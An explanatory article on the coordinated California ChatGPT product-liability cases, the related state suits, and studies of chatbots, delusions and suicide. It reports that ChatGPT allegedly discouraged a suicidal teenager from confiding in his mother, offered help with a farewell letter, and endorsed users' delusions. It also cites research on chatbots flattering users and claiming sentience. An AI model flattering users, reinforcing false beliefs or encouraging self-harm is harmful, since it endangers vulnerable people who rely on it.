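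They also wrote, without a footnote, that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The footnote to their next sentence, which describes human-like design as foreseeably harmful, cites a pilot study of using chatbots to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients. Their footnote to a sentence about users with "AI-related delusional disorder" cites a 2023 study of chatbots' potential for emotional support in different cultures. Judging by their titles, neither study was about psychosis. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, describes the petition as "a partisan presentation", which is fair.

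The lawyers did not have to prove any of this to have the cases coordinated. California allows coordination when suits in different courts share an important question of fact or law and one judge could handle them more efficiently. The petition relies on *McGhan*, a 1992 decision about some 600 breast-implant suits. The trial judge had refused coordination because the implants, the warnings and the injuries differed, but the appeal court disagreed. Coordinated cases do not have to go to trial together, and the judge can separate out any unusual ones. A court can therefore coordinate a suicide case with a delusion case without deciding that they involve the same kind of injury.

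### Why did the Raines object?

OpenAI filed a brief supporting coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which represents the estate of Soelberg's mother, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition after a hearing on 30 January 2026, and his order of 3 February covers twelve cases, including Raine, Brooks and First County Bank. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives the number as 13, probably because it counts a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton that Murphy left out over a question of proper notice.

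The order does not record why the two plaintiffs objected. Edelson PC represents both and describes its AI suits as "not cookie-cutter cases". On its website, the firm summarises Raine as a case about psychological dependence and encouragement of suicide.

Delay is probably the better explanation. The Raines had sued more than two months before the petitioners, and by September OpenAI was asking the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. The petitioners nevertheless wrote in November that discovery, the stage at which each side demands evidence from the other, had not begun in any of the cases. Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, which made OpenAI's own pending motion for a pause unnecessary.

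Six months later, the coordination judge, Ethan Schulman, was still settling who would lead the plaintiffs' side, so any fear the Raines had of delay was justified. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six, and warned them to work together without undue disagreement.

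The number of cases has kept growing. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits at a hearing on 24 July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman there could soon be 50 or more. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more on 14 October and expect them to join. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who has died. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. That idea is harmful to a teenager, but it is hard to say whether to class it with the delusions or the suicides.

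None of these procedural steps decides whether OpenAI is liable to the Raines. Mondaq, a legal analysis site, noted earlier in the litigation that the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. The Character.AI case, which had given the Raines some support, settled before any court reached those questions.

According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the legal defences are also likely to include free speech and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from claims over content that other people publish. The article also notes that OpenAI called ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases.

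### Eight states sue over the same mixture

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits contain large identical passages because the states share the same lawyers. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

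The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include suicide, violence, bad medical advice, paranoia and delusions, and poor tax advice. Combining such different harms makes more sense here than in the private suits, because a state that accuses a company of misleading consumers does not generally have to prove what caused a particular death. Each kind of harm can count as another reason the promise of safety was false. The eight suits also share much of their text, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

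### One design fault or several?

The three cases that became public in August 2025 show how much the grouping covers.

| | Adam Raine | Allan Brooks | Stein-Erik Soelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 16 | 47 | 56 |
| Known history | Suicidal thoughts from about age 11, by his own account | No mental illness | Alcoholism, suicide threats and attempts |
| Delusion | None alleged | Disputed | Yes, of persecution |
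| Harm | Died by suicide | Distress, damage to work and reputation | Killed his mother and himself |
| Alleged chatbot behaviour | Discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered help with a farewell letter | Endorsed a false theory and reassured him whenever he doubted it | Agreed that he was being watched and treated his mother as a suspect |

The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that the differences matter less than the product. Their petition attributes all the injuries to five features of ChatGPT: a memory full of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. On this theory, a user arrives with a troubling thought, the model endorses it and brings it up again in later chats, and the user spends less time with people who might disagree. The thought could be about suicide, a mathematical discovery or a mother's treachery.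 Adam and Brooks may have used the same version of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had gone back to an earlier version by the time Brooks asked about pi.

Sycophancy explains the Brooks and Soelberg cases well, but it does not explain the most damaging passage in Raine. Adam wanted someone to find out what he was planning and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to let that happen. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with him. The reply fits the allegation of dependence better, and the lawyers' list of five features is broad enough to include it. But the same list could describe different faults in Adam's case and Brooks's.

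A stronger argument for a shared fault is that OpenAI failed to act on warning signs. Its software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, and the company had helped develop classifiers that could have picked out Brooks's conversation, yet both conversations went on. Even so, the remedies would differ. Software can often recognise talk of self-harm from a single message, but to recognise Soelberg's delusion, it would have had to determine whether his mother was really spying on him. The safer design that the Raines propose, in which ChatGPT ends conversations about self-harm, would not have interrupted Brooks's conversation about encryption.

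It may also be hard to trace any reply to a particular feature. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. Discovery may show which safeguards were feasible, but it probably won't show that the same feature produced ChatGPT's advice to Adam and its praise for Brooks.

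The best support for separate proof comes from the federal suit over Soelberg's own death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause it in favour of the suit over his mother's killing, although both deaths followed the same conversations. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports part of his reasoning. A failure-to-warn claim depends on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about a particular risk, and the risk that Soelberg would harm himself may differ from the risk that he would harm his mother. If one man's conversations can raise two separate questions about what OpenAI knew or should have known, a teenager's suicide and a recruiter's false theory surely do too. That is an inference from Seeborg's reasoning, though, not a holding that binds Schulman.

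The parties' positions are a poor guide to how similar the cases are, because they change with the court. OpenAI emphasised similarity in both courts, supporting coordination of the state cases and asking Seeborg to let the state suit go first. *Estate Says OpenAI Suicide Suit Distinct From Murder Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that Soelberg's estate argued that its suit was not parallel to his mother's. Meanwhile, lawyers for other plaintiffs told the state court that their clients' cases had no appreciable differences beyond a short list. Each side had practical reasons for its view that had little to do with psychiatry.

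Sometimes the two harms occur in one person. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A jury could still accept the first allegation and reject the second.

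## What does the evidence show about chatbots, delusions and suicide?

Researchers have good evidence on whether chatbots reinforce delusions. Their figures on how often this happens are hard to interpret, and they have little evidence beyond individual cases on whether chatbots cause illness or death that would not otherwise have happened.

### Inside 19 people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered an open survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. Allan Brooks helped the team find participants. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so their sample can show how delusional conversations go but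 not how common they are.

The team wrote 28 codes for user or chatbot behaviours, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A Google language model then scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a code, and scores above a cutoff counted as a match. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, the model agreed with their majority view 77.9 per cent of the time. That rate of agreement is high enough to estimate broad rates but not to judge any single message.

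Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots, mostly GPT-4o where the team could identify the model, implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent. More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because one of the behaviours counted is simply restating what the user has said, which a good therapist also does. The figure for grand significance is more informative, as it was in Steven Adler's analysis of Brooks's transcript, though this study also lacks a comparison set of ordinary conversations.

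*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a companion analysis, reports that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 per cent of their messages, almost twice the users' rate. It also compares a statistical model in which only the user influences the chatbot with one in which influence runs both ways. The two-way model fitted the logs much better. This is decent evidence that the chatbots did more than echo what these users already believed. But the study wasn't an experiment, and a user whose illness was getting worse for other reasons might produce a similar pattern.

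Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, told Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*). Research that looks beyond people who report harm also supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world AI conversations, finds that chatbots distort users' picture of reality more by validating what users already believe than by inventing falsehoods. Users often sought that validation.

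### Do newer models do better?

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elaine Shen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written them. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* found that all three versions often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use.

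*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations rather than single statements, which poorly imitate three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. It took 589 stretches of chat from 18 deluded users, gave a newer model the original conversation up to a certain message, and had it write the next reply. Another language model judged the replies. In the original logs, chatbots showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, in 86.2 per cent of the replies scored for it. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6 per cent, and xAI's Grok 4.20 in about 70 per cent.

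Part of that improvement arises because the researchers picked stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, its rate was only 50.3 per cent. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3 and 15.6 per cent, which is still a large improvement. Progress was not steady, because GPT-4o had done worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

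Longer conversations made the models' replies worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies. This rose to 41.1 per cent when the conversation included 350 more earlier messages. The result agrees with the New York Times test of Brooks's transcript.

Models score far higher in tests that start with a new conversation. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, most of them involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. The weak point was exploring risk, meaning asking questions that would show how much danger the person was in, where the average score was 79.9. But GPT-4o played the patients, and the researchers could check its realism only against real conversations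 that involved no risk, because the studies that supplied them had excluded people at risk. It is therefore unknown how closely the simulated suicidal users resemble real ones.

Other tests use even shorter conversations. *DistressBench* (2026) contains 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 416 of its 419 multi-turn conversations have exactly three user messages. A model could pass such a test and still fail someone who, like Adam Raine, talks to it for months.

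OpenAI's own scores suggest that it had neglected delusions more than suicide. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standard in 77 per cent of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, but in only 27 per cent of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems. An October update brought both scores above 90 per cent. OpenAI wrote the tests and the standard, so the levels mean little, but the gap between 77 and 27 is hard to dismiss. In the same post, the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Brooks and Soelberg had used ChatGPT before that change.

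### Half a million users a week, or 28 patients in three years?

The most quoted figures on frequency also come from OpenAI's October 2025 post. The company estimates that in a given week 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. It gave no head count, but TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million. At 800 million, the three groups would be about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people respectively. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

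These are counts of messages that software flagged as worrying, and OpenAI warns that trying to detect rare conditions produces many false alarms. If its detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The software also misses people who hide their symptoms. The figures don't measure what ChatGPT caused, because a service of this size would have many psychotic and suicidal users even if it did not affect anyone's mind.

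Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the hospital records of patients with psychosis for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and three raters read the notes, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. The raters judged that 28 patients had psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used one without apparent harm.

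The 28 patients made up 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 people who had received mental health care there since December 2022, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of the 28, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of the patients who had delusions about AI without using it. The chatbot was an amplifier in 64 per cent of the cases, worsening existing symptoms, and the object of the delusion in 21 per cent. It was rarely a catalyst that set off new symptoms.

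Søren Dinesen Østergaard, whose 2023 editorial had raised the possibility of such cases, led a similar search in the Central Denmark Region. Among nearly 54,000 patients, his group found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Eleven of the 38 had delusions. The notes on 32 other patients described uses that looked constructive, such as relieving loneliness or understanding symptoms.

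| | OpenAI | Vanderbilt | Central Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone using ChatGPT in a given week | 215,712 mental health patients | About 54,000 psychiatric patients |
| Period | One week | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 |
| What counts | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in messages | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use | Any apparent harm from a chatbot to a patient's mental health |
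| How found | Software reading chats | Keyword search of clinical notes | Keyword search of clinical notes |
| Share | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07%, or 0.02% for delusions alone |

OpenAI's 0.07 per cent counts people who might be psychotic for any reason, while Vanderbilt's 0.013 per cent counts patients whose psychosis clinicians had tied to a chatbot. The gap therefore doesn't show that the hospital missed four cases in five or that the company exaggerated. A person with untreated psychosis who chats every night would appear only in OpenAI's figure, and a patient who became ill after using a chatbot but never showed it in the chat would appear only in Vanderbilt's. The match between OpenAI's figure and the Danish one is a coincidence. The two hospital searches used similar methods and found similar, very low rates of delusions.

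Those rates are almost certainly too low, because a search can find only what clinicians wrote down, and staff in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg". Keith Sakata's 12 patients in one year also suggest that the rates are too low. But John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a large Boston hospital, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that the wave of such patients he expected after reading the news never came. Vanderbilt's clinicians began their search because they had noticed a rise in such patients, so their hospital may not be typical either.

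### Was it GPT-4o?

Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's sycophancy. But about 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so if cases had arrived at a constant rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in that period.

The excess of eight is too large to put down to luck, but it could easily come from growth in chatbot use and in clinicians' readiness to record it. If these together had made a recorded case four times as likely in an average month after May 2024 as before, we would expect 23 or 24 cases in the later period even if GPT-4o had no effect. ChatGPT's audience alone probably grew more than fourfold. The timing is therefore consistent with the theory that a flattering model made people worse, but is hardly evidence for it.

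Another collection of cases has the same problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project about themselves or someone close to them. Among the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its most sycophantic update and expanded ChatGPT's memory that April. OpenAI soon withdrew the update, so it can't account for six months of cases. The memory expansion is a more plausible explanation. But the Human Line Project began collecting these reports in August 2025, the same month as the press accounts of Brooks and Soelberg, and people tend to report what has happened recently.

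### Which came first, the chatbot or the illness?

Someone who is becoming psychotic often sleeps badly, withdraws from friends and looks for explanations of strange experiences, all of which make a chatbot more attractive, especially late at night. Heavy use may therefore be an early symptom of the illness rather than its cause, a possibility researchers call reverse causation. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers". She thinks chatbots could worsen psychosis in people who are already falling ill.

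This also explains how most of the Vanderbilt patients could be in a first episode even though the chatbot was rarely a catalyst. A first episode usually builds up over weeks or months before the patient sees a doctor, so there are already symptoms for a chatbot to amplify. But the raters worked from notes made afterwards, and it is hard to tell from these whether a suspicion predates the patient's first conversation with the chatbot about it.

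The Human Line Project's reports suggest nearly the opposite. Raters thought that 44.9 per cent described a new mental illness and only 11.4 per cent the worsening of an old one. But relatives and friends wrote about half of the reports, and the form had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people writing about themselves, 54.7 per cent mentioned an earlier diagnosis. The raters also agreed poorly on what counted as a new illness. The hospital's finding is probably closer to the truth, although it would leave out people who, like Brooks, never reach a psychiatric hospital.

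University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* notes that people use AI for mental health advice most between 18 and 21, which are also peak years for psychosis to begin. So many young people would be talking to a chatbot when they fell ill even if it had not contributed to their illness.

Reports of single cases usually have these problems too. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a patient with no earlier psychosis or mania. That history makes the chatbot look like a cause, but the patient was also severely sleep-deprived. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors treated the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the main one.

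The evidence lacks a comparison group. Researchers would need to follow people at similar risk who use chatbots to different degrees, and record when their symptoms and heavy use began. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. That should help show whether symptoms or heavy use came first. OpenAI could probably do more, since it knows exactly when it changed its models and could check whether signs of distress rose among the same users afterwards.

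A chatbot that only amplifies existing delusions can still do harm. If it turns a mild suspicion into a firm belief, it may cause a hospital stay or a killing that would not otherwise have happened, even though the person was already ill. In Soelberg's case, this is more plausible than the claim that the chatbot made him ill.

### The randomised trial on dependence

Emotional dependence is the only harm in this debate that researchers have studied in a large experiment. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes the experiment, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use.

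People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of others and depended on it more, though the effects were small. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the hours, so lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the changes over time may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. The link with longer use is the finding most relevant to a heavy user like Adam Raine, but even this study, the best on dependence, doesn't establish which caused which.

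### What bears on suicide?

There is less evidence on suicide than on delusions, and much of it comes from people who were also deluded. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in their chat logs in which users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, or about seven times. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Morrin and colleagues found four deaths by suicide among their 185 reports, all described by other people, and the Danish search found six patients whose chatbot use appeared to involve suicidality or self-harm.

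These cases show that chatbots sometimes give dangerous replies to suicidal people. They can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides, because none of these studies compares users with similar people who didn't use chatbots. Chatbots could even lower the risk for some people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), which reports the trial on dependence, cites earlier work suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and may help to prevent suicide. Among 1.2 million people a week, chatbots could help many and harm some, and an average would hide both effects.

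The findings on psychosis do little to settle *Raine v. OpenAI*. The Vanderbilt team discarded records in which the main diagnosis did not include psychosis, so a teenager with suicidal thoughts and no delusions would not have counted as a case, whatever a chatbot had said to him. The team found that chatbots rarely act as a catalyst for psychotic symptoms, but OpenAI can't fairly cite that to argue that ChatGPT did not contribute to Adam's death. Adam's parents do not allege that he had delusions, so evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions does not support their case either.

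The low rates don't help OpenAI much either. A court has to decide what happened to one person, and a harm that is very rare in the population can still be the most likely explanation of a particular death. The most relevant result is that models became worse at discouraging self-harm as conversations grew longer. This supports the family's claim that the danger lay in the design. But the conversations studied came from deluded users, and the rate at which models fail doesn't show whether a better reply would have kept Adam alive.
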